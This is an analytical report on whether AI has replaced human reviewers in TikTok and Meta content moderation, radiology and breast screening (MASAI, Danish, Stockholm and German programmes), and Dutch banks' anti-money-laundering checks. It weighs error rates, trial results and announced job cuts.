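Wrong removals are easier to count, because the people who posted the content can complain. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, nearly one for every 20 it removed, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Agence Europe reports that users across all platforms in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions over two years and got 30% of them overturned. These figures leave out users who didn't appeal, but they include some errors that the platforms hadn't spotted themselves.

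### Did AI cause TikTok's cuts?

There is good evidence that software now does work TikTok's moderators used to do. Automated systems detected 49% of violations involving mental and behavioural health in 2023 and 90% in the first half of 2025, according to Social Media Today's account of the EU reports. For youth safety and wellbeing, the share rose from 38% to 77%. Worldwide, automation accounted for 87% of video removals in the last quarter of 2025 and, according to Elton, over 97% in the second quarter of 2026, although TikTok may have changed its definition in between.

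The timing also fits, since the EU team shrank fastest during 2025. Two of the usual alternative explanations seem weak: fewer posts to check, because TikTok's audience was growing, and looser rules, because it was removing more videos.

The remaining alternative explanation is that TikTok moved the work elsewhere. The EU totals don't show where moderators are based, and the London plan involved other sites and outside companies as well as AI. AI is probably the main reason TikTok could moderate a larger EU audience with fewer people. But the 400 or so London jobs can't all be counted as automated, because TikTok said that third parties would take over some of the work.

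### Meta's turn to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more of its moderation to advanced AI over the next few years and "reduce our reliance on third-party vendors". Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explains that these vendors are companies such as Accenture, whose staff review posts under contract. The new systems are built on large language models, which can handle context better than older classifiers. Meta said it would deploy them only once they consistently did better than its existing methods, and that people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

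In Meta's early results, AI systems did some checking that nobody had done before, such as stopping 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. That work doesn't make any moderator redundant, because no moderator was spending time on it. The threat to jobs was more direct in tests on adult sexual solicitation, where the AI found twice as much violating content as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

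Meta then cut 10% of its total workforce, about 8,000 jobs, and moved another 7,000 employees to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that the dismissed employees included members of Meta's integrity teams, which deal with harmful content and abuse.

The Financial Times report in June on Meta's plan to automate over 90% of review for some formats also said that language models had already taken over about half of the review requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. Accounts of the report disagree about when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, gives 2026. If the 2026 date is right, Meta shifted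 about half of these requests to language models in less than six months, and much of that shift may have come after it promised to wait for consistently better results.

Meta would cut contractors first because it could simply let their contracts expire, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. The contractors' work had helped make this possible, since the models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said the models were better. Some employees disagreed, saying that Meta was moving too fast, the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts, and the company had too few measures of how well the models performed. Meta also rejected this criticism.

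By November, employees were complaining of "skeleton teams", and some said whole teams had disappeared. According to Harrison Dupré, one told the Guardian that they had repeatedly tried to contact particular teams about a problem, only to find that Meta had disbanded them. Employees also said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

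### Can Meta's accuracy figures answer its staff?

Even if Meta is right that the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people and finds 10% more violations, users could still see more mistakes. Suppose that human reviewers make 100 errors in every 1,000 decisions and the AI makes 87. If the AI makes 15% more decisions than people did, the total number of errors is about the same, and if it makes more decisions than that, the total rises. The AI could also perform poorly in particular languages, as the employees described, despite a better average. The 13% figure is also far below the 60% in Meta's March announcement, which suggests that Meta chose some of its best early results to publicise.

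Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But that content amounts to hundreds of billions of items, nearly all of which were never candidates for removal. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million items and still been under 0.1%.

Meta's EU filing looks worse on missed content. Trujillo and colleagues list Facebook's automated moderation in the second half of 2025 as having a rounded accuracy of 1.00 but a recall of only 0.52. Both figures can be true because most posts are harmless, so a system that misses half of the harmful ones is still right about almost all posts. Instagram's recall was 0.73. Platforms don't seem to calculate recall in the same way (YouTube reported 0.0015 for user content), so these figures are a poor basis for ranking Facebook against TikTok.

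Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks its rules, by labeling samples of that content. This is a better estimate of what Meta misses than a count of removals. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from about 0.19% to 0.15% in the last quarter of 2025. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.

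Meta attributes the Instagram figure to improvements in reviewers' training and working methods, which changed how they labelled the samples. By that account, better-trained reviewers recognised about 50% more of this content. The estimate of what the software misses therefore depends on how well people label the samples, and Meta says it is now introducing AI into that work too. If the AI that labels the samples misses the same bad posts as the AI that moderates the platform, measured prevalence could fall while users see just as many of them.

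### Did AI cause Meta's cuts?

It is unusually easy to argue that AI reduced Meta's moderation workforce, at least among contractors, because Meta said in advance that the software would take over reviews and that the company would use fewer vendors as a result. The June account of expiring contracts fits that plan.

The cuts to Meta's own integrity teams are harder to attribute. They were part of company-wide cuts during a period of very heavy spending on AI. Some of those employees may have lost their jobs because software could do their work, and others because Meta wanted the money for something else. By 2025, Meta had also focused its proactive searches on illegal and severe content, which would have left fewer posts for people to review regardless of what language models could do.

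The size of the cut is uncertain too. Meta did not say in its March announcement how many vendor jobs will go, and its EU filings are less useful than TikTok's. Facebook and Instagram share their moderators, and some moderators who read languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also review posts from outside the EU, according to Trujillo and colleagues. A 50% fall in review requests would halve the team only if the remaining cases took no longer to review than the ones the software handled.

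### The Barcelona contract

Telus, an outsourcing company whose staff moderated posts for Meta, cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract there. The cuts could be an early result of the policy that Meta announced the following March, but Meta could equally have moved the work to a cheaper supplier or wanted fewer posts reviewed.

The dispute over the Financial Times report affects whether language models could have replaced some of the Barcelona moderators. They could have if they took over half of Meta's human review requests during 2025. If that happened in 2026, it was too late to explain the job cuts, and an AI explanation would have to rest on Meta's older classifiers. Narrower enforcement and relocation are possible explanations under either date.

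Barcelona lost 2,062 Telus jobs, but human review may not have shrunk at all if the posts handled there went to moderators in another city. Without a record of what happened to those posts, it seems wrong to count these jobs as replaced by AI.

### Is it better for people not to do this work?

There is a serious argument for welcoming some of these cuts, because it is hard to justify making another person watch a beheading video that software can recognise from a previous upload. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, told Elton that the job meant watching pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rapes, self-harm and animal abuse. *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, lists sparing reviewers from the worst content among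 the possible benefits of Meta's plan. Meta also gives repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work better suited to technology.

But a smaller team can see just as much of this material. Suppose that 100 moderators each review 200 posts a day, 20 of them graphic. If software handles half of the posts, all of them harmless, and the employer halves the team, the remaining 50 moderators still review 200 posts each, but 40 of those are now graphic. The team's total exposure is unchanged, while each moderator's doubles. If the software instead handles half of the graphic posts and half of the rest, total exposure halves, but each remaining moderator sees as much as before. Exposure per person falls only if the software handles a larger share of the graphic posts than of the rest, or if the employer keeps more people than it needs.

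So the welfare argument supports automating the review of the most disturbing posts, but doesn't by itself support cutting the team. An employer that wanted to protect its moderators could use the saved time to shorten their shifts with graphic material or give them more time away from it. That costs money, and Woods's law of stretched systems suggests that the saved time would go into reviewing more cases instead.

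Who does the remaining work also matters. APC says moderation has long depended on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma", and the British unions say that moderators in places like Kenya and the Philippines face gruelling conditions and poverty pay. When a platform moves a queue from London to one of those countries, the same videos go to people who probably have less power to refuse them.

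## Did AI reduce the number of radiologists?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected software to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Since then the number of radiologists has grown in the United States and the United Kingdom. But in breast screening in Denmark and Sweden, AI has cut the number of times radiologists read each scan by a third to a half, apparently without making the screening worse.

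### Jobs, pay and vacancies

The number of radiologists in the US has grown since Hinton's forecast, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 31,960 in May 2023. *Radiologists*, an Arizona State University careers page, gives 32,450 and a projection of 34,120 for 2035. The difference between 31,960 and 32,450 is well within the bureau's margin of error, so those two figures alone don't show growth.

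Pay and vacancies are better evidence of demand. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the average American radiologist earned $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was perhaps 10%. Vacancy rates were at a record high, as was the number of training places, at 1,208. If AI were replacing radiologists, hospitals would probably stop advertising jobs before they cut any.

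In the UK, every radiology department responded to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. At the end of 2025 the National Health Service (NHS) had the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultant radiologists, 4.3% more than a year earlier. In England, the number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 9% in the most recent financial year. The college estimates the shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants, up from 29% in 2024, and expects it to reach 40% by 2030.

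The college represents radiologists and has campaigned for more of them for over a decade. The shortfall it reports also estimates how many more radiologists safe care would require, not how many jobs hospitals are trying to fill. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze, twice the share in 2024, while 11 doctors applied for every training place. So the NHS is short of radiologists largely because it hasn't paid for enough of them, and an employer in that position could easily use AI as a reason to leave posts empty. The national total has kept growing so far, but small and medium-sized hospitals lost an average of 1.4% of their consultants a year over five years.

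British radiologists take almost six years to train after choosing the specialty. If the NHS had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, it would have had hardly any newly trained British consultants from about 2022. Rishi Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that Hinton has since revised the forecast.

### Most radiology AI has not saved much time

Three-quarters of UK radiology departments now use AI, most often to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it for interpretation, 13% told the college it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and nearly all the rest had noticed no change. One radiologist described having to check the AI's findings on stroke scans, often concluding that they were wrong, and then explain this in the report.

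Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, similarly says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that tools for detecting possible abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to work out which detections are real.

These are department heads' impressions of a single year, and some of the tools were new. AI looks more promising for drafting reports. Of the departments that use it for this, 24% said it had reduced their workload, but only 11% of all departments use it this way. So for most kinds of scan, AI hasn't yet saved much time that would let employers cut jobs.

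Breast screening is different because most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan. If software makes the second reading unnecessary, only one radiologist has to read the scan.

### The MASAI trial

The main evidence comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram without AI. The other group's scans went through these steps:

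1. Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Scans with scores from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The software marked suspicious areas on the images to help the radiologists.
4. The radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests.

Using AI in mammography screening reduced radiologists' screen reading by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Reads per scan fell from two to about 1.1, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

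*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening also detected 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller difference, which *Augmentation or erosion?* explains could have been due to chance. About 1.5% of women in each group were recalled unnecessarily.

The trial compared two unaided radiologists with, in most cases, one radiologist helped by software that sorted and marked the scans, so it can't show that one radiologist is better than two.

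### Did the radiologists miss more cancers?

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't by itself show that screening improved. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next scheduled one. For women who have had their last screening, the count covers the following two years.

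Interval cancers give breast screening a record of harm among the cases that reviewers passed as clear, which content moderation lacks. The record is imperfect because, by estimates that ecancer cites, radiologists could have spotted only 20–30% of these cancers on the earlier mammogram. The rest were invisible or had not yet developed. The record also takes time to collect, and the MASAI researchers had to wait two years for it.

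Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cancers), or 12% fewer with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI method narrowly met the researchers' preset criterion for "non-inferior", which was to rule out a 20% increase.

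The 12% difference came to 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women and could easily be chance, so the trial is weak evidence that radiologists using AI missed fewer cancers. News coverage nevertheless presented the difference as a reduction that AI had achieved. The trial is good evidence that radiologists could do 44% less reading without missing many more cancers.

The benefit of finding the extra cancers in the AI group is also unclear. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening or never caused the woman any trouble. The next screening round should help distinguish between these possibilities, because it should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI is catching dangerous ones early.

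The trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so a programme that relied on junior staff for its single reads might do worse.

### Routine use in Denmark

The Capital Region of Denmark began using AI to sort mammograms in November 2021. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it. At first, scans with an AI score of 5 or less went to one senior breast radiologist and the rest went to two. In May 2022 the region raised the cut-off to 7, so more scans went to a single radiologist, with no change in staff.

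Double reading of the second group would have taken 116,492 reads. The radiologists did 38,977 fewer, a cut of 33.5%. The rate of unnecessary recalls fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the share of women found to have cancer rose by 18%.

The rise in detection may have little to do with AI. Women in the second group had gone a median of 993 days since their previous screening, also about 18% longer than the 845 days in the first. If new cancers appear at a steady rate, the longer gap could account for nearly all of the increase. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* describes an editorial in which the radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald point out that some women were followed for as little as 180 days, too short a time to count interval cancers properly. So the Danish figures are much better evidence about workload than about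 missed cancers.

Andreas Lauritzen told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that AI "reallocates" radiologists' time "to more pressing tasks", such as high-risk scans and diagnostic work on recalled women. The study measured reads rather than working hours or staff, so it can't confirm this. The number of recalled women also fell, from 1,875 to 1,430. Radiologists could have given each of these women more time, but an employer looking for savings could instead have cut hours for both reading scans and diagnostic work.

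### What the freed radiologist did in Stockholm

Capio S:t Göran hospital in Stockholm went further and replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram with software. It first ran a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI system all read the mammograms of 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. *One AI, one radiologist*, by Mark Nicholls, reports the results.

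| Readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 861 |

The hospital adopted the second arrangement in June 2023. One radiologist and the AI read each scan independently, and if either flags it, at least two radiologists discuss whether to recall the woman. The radiologist can't see the AI's result while reading, which avoids automation bias at that stage.

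Before the change, Capio S:t Görans Sjukhus said that one radiologist would move from screening to more advanced diagnostic work and help keep queues short. Karin Dembrower, the head physician who ran the trial, later told a conference that the evening and weekend reading had ended and that staff could spend more time on women with a diagnosis. The wait for patients fell from five or six weeks to nothing, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024). After the trial's publication, the hospital reported that it also found it easier to attract radiologists, who wanted to work with the new technology, which suggests that it was not trying to get rid of them.

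The hospital used the time it saved to cut overtime, clear a backlog and do other medical work. Dembrower led the project and is the main source for this account, so a staff list from before and after would be stronger evidence. Job cuts could still come later, now that the backlog is gone.

The hospital removed half of its readers, but total reading time fell by only 36%, probably partly because the new pair flagged more scans (8.7% against 7.4%) and radiologists had to discuss them. Cancer detection did not fall. The reported rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, although AuntMinnie's own counts, 93 cancers in 16,217 scans and 154 in 26,629, give rates of 5.7 and 5.8, which is practically no change.

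### Keeping both readers in Germany

German screening sites kept double reading when they tried AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 radiologists who could choose for each scan whether to use an AI-supported viewer. The software tagged scans that looked normal and raised an alert if a radiologist was about to pass a scan it had classified as highly suspicious.

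Detection was 17.6% higher with the AI viewer, after adjusting for when radiologists chose to use it. Radiologists averaged 39 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Normal scans are probably quicker to read anyway, so the gap doesn't measure how much time the AI saved, but it does show how reading time per case could fall in a programme that still had two people read every scan.

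The four programmes compare as follows, leaving out any group discussions of flagged scans.

| Programme | Human reads per scan without AI | With AI | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI trial | 2 | about 1.1 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Capital Region of Denmark | 2 | about 1.3 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Stockholm hospital, as reported | 2 | 1 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| German sites | 2 | 2 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

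Detection rose by a similar amount whether or not the programme kept the second human reader. The comparison is rough because the women, machines and software all differed. Still, it suggests that the software produced most of any gain, and that a second radiologist adds little when the software is in use. Having fewer people read each case does not necessarily make review worse, at least where a person still sees every case.

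### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Reading scans is less than half of a radiologist's work. The college estimates that British consultants spend 48% of their time on it, and Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals that put the figure at 36%. Radiologists spend the rest of their time on things like advising other doctors, teaching, and meetings about patients' treatment.

If AI halved the reading time for every type of scan, which is far more than it has done so far, British consultants would save 24% of their working hours. On the college's figures, the NHS has 68 of every 100 radiologists it needs. With that saving, it would need 76 instead of 100, and would still be about a tenth short.

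Hospitals can also cut other costs before they dismiss anyone. The NHS spent £362 million in 2025 on overtime, temporary staff and outside companies to get scans read, and two-thirds of it went to the outside companies. If AI saved a lot of reading time, the NHS could send these companies fewer scans, as Meta can with its moderation contractors. About 650 British consultants now do most of their work for such companies, more than twice as many as five years ago. They are probably the radiologists most at risk of losing work, because remote reading involves few of the other duties that protect hospital radiologists' jobs.

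Demand has also grown, though not in the same way everywhere. The number of screening mammograms depends on how many women the programme invites, so faster reading doesn't generate more of them. Demand elasticity in screening is therefore close to zero, as it is for a moderation queue. Screening radiologists kept their jobs because they could move to other work, where there was a shortage.

For other scans, faster reading may well create more work. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year, Mousa reports, but no radiologists lost their jobs. In the US, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners were also getting faster, so faster reading caused only part of this growth.

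The recent growth in scanning in Britain has had less to do with how quickly scans can be read. The number of CT scans from emergency departments doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, although attendance per person was stable. The college blames changes in clinical guidelines, an ageing population and doctors' growing reluctance to take risks, and thinks many of the scans are unnecessary. If hospitals took its advice and ordered fewer, they would reduce the demand for scans, which is one of the main protections for radiologists' jobs.

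In the US, regulation matters more. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a doctor to read the scan and sign the report when the software is only an assistive tool. Software that works alone has to meet a much higher standard, including proof that it rejects images it can't handle. Many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, and one policy carries an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A Swedish hospital can also drop one mammogram reader and still have a doctor look at every scan, but in the US usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

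Payment rules have mattered too. From 2001, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, paid radiologists about $7 extra for each mammogram they read with an earlier generation of detection software. This gave clinics no reason to employ fewer radiologists, because Medicare paid for the software in addition to a radiologist. By 2010, radiologists were using the software on about 74% of mammograms. A large study found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers, and Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018.

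The importance of each explanation therefore depends on the country. Legal rules didn't keep the second reader in place in Stockholm or Copenhagen, so the shortage of radiologists and their other work must explain most of what happened there. In the US, the rules have prevented any test of whether hospitals would cut radiologists if they could.

### Hospital executives who want AI to read alone

Some American hospital executives would like AI to take over some of radiologists' work. Mitchell Katz, the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the country's largest public hospital system, told a forum in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that Katz wants AI to do the first reading of mammograms, with radiologists checking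 only those it flags as abnormal. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said this would be "a game-changer".

Letting software read scans alone would be a much bigger change than anything in Denmark or Sweden. In Stockholm, the software and the radiologist together flag under 9% of scans. If similar software worked alone, more than 90% of women would get a result that no person had checked.

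The Stockholm trial and the German study both give Katz some support. In Stockholm, AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. In the German study, radiologists found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 scans that the AI had tagged as normal in the AI group. At 39 seconds each, reading all those scans once takes about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours per cancer. An American radiologist who earns $520,000 for 2,000 hours' work costs $260 an hour, so each of those cancers would cost about $22,000 to find, if a single reader could find them all. That is not obviously a bad price for finding a cancer, though an executive may see it as waste.

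David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital group, said that when its AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about three times in 10,000. Any such error rate would be low, because only about 70 women in 10,000 have a cancer to miss, but this one is surprisingly low even so. In MASAI, the control group had about 18 interval cancers per 10,000 women after two radiologists had read every scan. Lubarsky's figure excludes high-risk women, and it may cover a shorter period or count only cancers visible on the scan.

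Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". His claim is hard to reconcile with the Stockholm trial for screening mammograms, but it is more plausible for complicated CT scans, where a radiologist must check for dozens of possible problems. According to Mousa, most approved tools in 2025 checked for a single finding in a single type of image, and their accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that hadn't supplied their training data.

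The same problem has come up in breast screening. Researchers ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal care at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect patients, and had to reset its thresholds because the images differed too much from the earlier data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* concludes that such systems need continuous monitoring. A badly set threshold is much easier to notice while people are still reading the scans. In Stockholm, researchers could count the cancers that AI missed because two radiologists had also read every scan. A hospital where only AI read the scans would learn of most missed cancers when the women became ill.

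Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, says in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* that radiologists' pay is less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, so replacing all of them wouldn't rescue its finances. That is true, but 1% is still $92 million, and hospitals cut staff to save far less. The savings would have to cover the cost of the software and any legal claims, though.

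Seth, a radiologist who works for the software company Rad AI, thinks liability is the real obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. A radiologist who signs a report is clearly responsible for it. Without a radiologist, the hospital and the software company could each blame the other, and the vendors' terms already disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. Rad AI has an interest in radiologists staying employed and buying tools, but Seth's argument doesn't depend on the AI being inaccurate. A hospital that trusted the software completely would still need someone to be liable for its mistakes.

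Nicholls reports that attention in Stockholm is already shifting to the trial's AI-only results. The hospital first took one of the two readers off each scan and gave that person other work. AI-only reading would free the second reader too, but the hospital no longer has a queue to clear.

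## What happened to fraud and money-laundering reviewers?

Dutch banks employ about 13,000 people to look for money laundering, and in late 2025 they expected a fifth of those jobs to go within two years, partly because of AI. It will be hard to tell whether the checking gets worse, because a bank that overlooks a money launderer usually doesn't find out. A breast-screening programme, by contrast, can count the women it cleared who are later diagnosed with cancer.

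### How a bank's alert queue works

Banks process too many payments for people to read, so software screens them and raises an alert when something is unusual. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring* gives the example of a rule that raises an alert for any cash deposit above €10,000. An investigator then looks for an innocent explanation. If the customer has just sold a car, the investigator clears the alert. If nothing reasonably rules out money laundering, the bank must send a report to the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), a government office that passes suspicious cases to the police and other agencies. The bank may also restrict or close the customer's account.

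Money-laundering checks happen after a payment has gone through, but fraud checks often have to happen before, so the software holds the payment until an investigator releases it. Missed fraud is also better recorded than missed money laundering, because fraud victims tend to notice that their money is gone, while a drug dealer's cash deposit takes no money from anyone else's account.

Most simple rules look at one kind of behaviour and use a fixed threshold, so they produce many false alerts. Banks can use two kinds of machine-learning model to deal with this. A detection model looks at many aspects of a customer's behaviour at once and raises its own alerts, including some that rules would miss, so it can give investigators more to do. A noise-reduction model is meant to reduce their workload by discarding or ranking existing alerts before investigators start work.

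The association stresses that analysts still decide whether to report a customer, but no analyst reviews an alert that a model discards. A bank can therefore truthfully say that a person approves every report, even if software alone clears thousands of customers.

### What removing false alerts saves, and what it hides

Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 warrant a report. An investigator spends 20 minutes on a false alert and three hours on a real one, and has 6,000 minutes a month for this work. The bank then installs a model that discards 60% of the false alerts and 4% of the real ones.

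| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts that reach investigators | 9,500 | 3,800 |
| Real alerts that reach investigators | 500 | 480 |
| Minutes of work | 280,000 | 162,400 |
| Investigators needed | 47 | 27 |
| Share of alerts that lead to a report | 5% | 11% |

The number of alerts falls by 57%, but the work falls by only 42% because real cases take the longest and nearly all of them remain. The bank can still manage with 20 fewer investigators. The share of alerts that are real cases has more than doubled, although the bank now misses 20 real cases a month.

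To find all 20 real alerts, the bank would have to read every discarded alert, which would take the 20 investigators it has just saved. It could instead read a random sample of 500, which would take fewer than two investigators. But only about one discarded alert in 286 is real, so the sample would contain one or two on average, and none in roughly one month out of six. The bank would need many months of samples to estimate with any precision how many real alerts it is missing.

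The model's training can make this worse. A noise-reduction model may learn from past decisions, such as whether an investigator escalated an alert, or whether the bank filed a report or dropped the customer. The association admits that there is "no gold standard" among these. If investigators have always cleared a certain kind of laundering because it looks innocent, the model will learn to discard those alerts, and nobody will read the ones that could correct the mistake.

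A good average can also hide poor results on one type of case. The association warns that a bank has less control over individual risks with one general model than with several small models that each look for a single risk. In the example, the 20 lost cases could be spread across every type, or they could be nearly all the cases of one rare type.

The old rules can still miss launderers, since a customer who deposits €9,000 at a time never triggers the €10,000 rule. If the bank combined noise reduction with a better detection model, it might catch more launderers with fewer people. It might catch even more if it kept the 20 investigators and gave them the new model's alerts. The choice is about money, and Dutch banks have mostly said they want the savings.

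### The Dutch hiring boom

Dutch banks built up these departments under pressure from prosecutors and the central bank. ING in 2018 and ABN AMRO in 2021 each paid hundreds of millions of euros to settle with prosecutors over serious failures to prevent money laundering. The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), supervises these checks and also required many banks to carry out long repair programmes.

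Dutch banks filed nearly 250,000 reports of unusual transactions in 2020 and over 530,000 in 2024, according to *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026) by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office. By 2024, the eight banks whose supervision the audit examined had the equivalent of about 13,000 full-time staff on this work. Their costs for this work rose from €1.16 billion in 2021 to about €1.6 billion in 2024, an increase of 16.7% after inflation.

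More reports didn't necessarily mean better checking. At one large bank, the auditors found that reports filed during peaks were of much lower quality than the rest, mainly because staff had used standard texts without explaining the case. Investigators can apparently report a customer without proper review, just as they can clear one. Some of the peaks appeared to come from deadlines the bank had agreed with DNB.

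### The cuts that banks have announced

In October 2025, executives from ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank and ASN Bank told a conference that the hiring drive for money-laundering checks was over. Dutch banks expected to cut about 2,600 of their 13,000 jobs in these checks within two years, according to Dutch News' *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025), which cites Financieele Dagblad. The banking association puts the cost of all 13,000 jobs at €1.4 billion a year, or about €108,000 each, so the cut would save around €280 million a year.

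ABN AMRO announced the following month that it would have 5,200 fewer full-time jobs across the bank in 2028 than in 2024, about half of them through attrition. It had already cut over 1,000 during 2025. Dutch News (2025), citing the newspaper AD, reported that some 35% of staff in customer service, operations and money-laundering checks were likely to go. By March, Dutch News' *ING to cut 1,250 jobs worldwide, many in anti-money laundering* (2026) was describing this as a plan to "replace 35% of staff in its anti-money-laundering division with AI". The earlier report covers three kinds of work and doesn't attribute the whole cut to AI, so it is risky to treat 35% as the share of investigators whom software will replace.

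ING announced in March 2026 that it would cut about 1,250 jobs worldwide that year, some of them in its anti-money-laundering division of about 6,000 people. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that tracks restructuring, reports that up to 950 of those jobs are in the Netherlands, mainly in money-laundering checks and related work. The division would shrink by at most about 21%, if all 1,250 cuts were made there.

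Rabobank may cut external staff first. Its head of financial crime, Philippe Vollot, told AML Intelligence that the bank could trim them because it had nearly finished building up its operations. As with Meta's moderation contractors, such cuts are easy to make and may not show up in a bank's count of its own employees.

Nearly all of these numbers come from plans. The audit office counted about 13,000 staff in 2024, and Dutch News was still using that figure in March 2026. The figure may have been out of date by then. Either way, the evidence that the banks intend to shrink these departments is better than the evidence of how far they have shrunk.

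### Is AI the reason?

ING said that AI and other technology would let it automate more of the checks, which largely follow fixed procedures, and that output could grow without a similar rise in spending. Jaap van der Molen, ABN AMRO's head of financial crime, told the October conference that AI could in principle build an entire case file, leaving analysts to verify the results.

According to DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026*, banks still relied heavily on traditional rules, and AI was most useful for helping analysts find documents and record their findings. These tools did not directly make decisions about customers or transactions. Only a few banks were exploring models that help detect risks. One example in ABN AMRO's *How AI helps us create long-term value* is GAIVA, a tool that summarises client conversations for the bank's money-laundering analysts.

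Tools like this can shorten each case and so reduce the staff a department needs. DNB also said the major banks had made significant progress within a year. But in 2025 the software mostly fetched and summarised documents, and it had not yet taken over the work of 2,600 people. The banks seem to have based their targets partly on what they expected AI to do by 2027 or 2028.

They also gave a reason unrelated to AI, which is that they had cleared their backlogs. This is plausible but can't explain everything. A bank that has to re-examine old customer files needs extra people only until it finishes. However, the audit office found that by 2024 most of the cost came from regular operations, although the finance ministry was still blaming the repair programmes. Most of the programmes running in 2020 also hadn't finished by the end of 2024.

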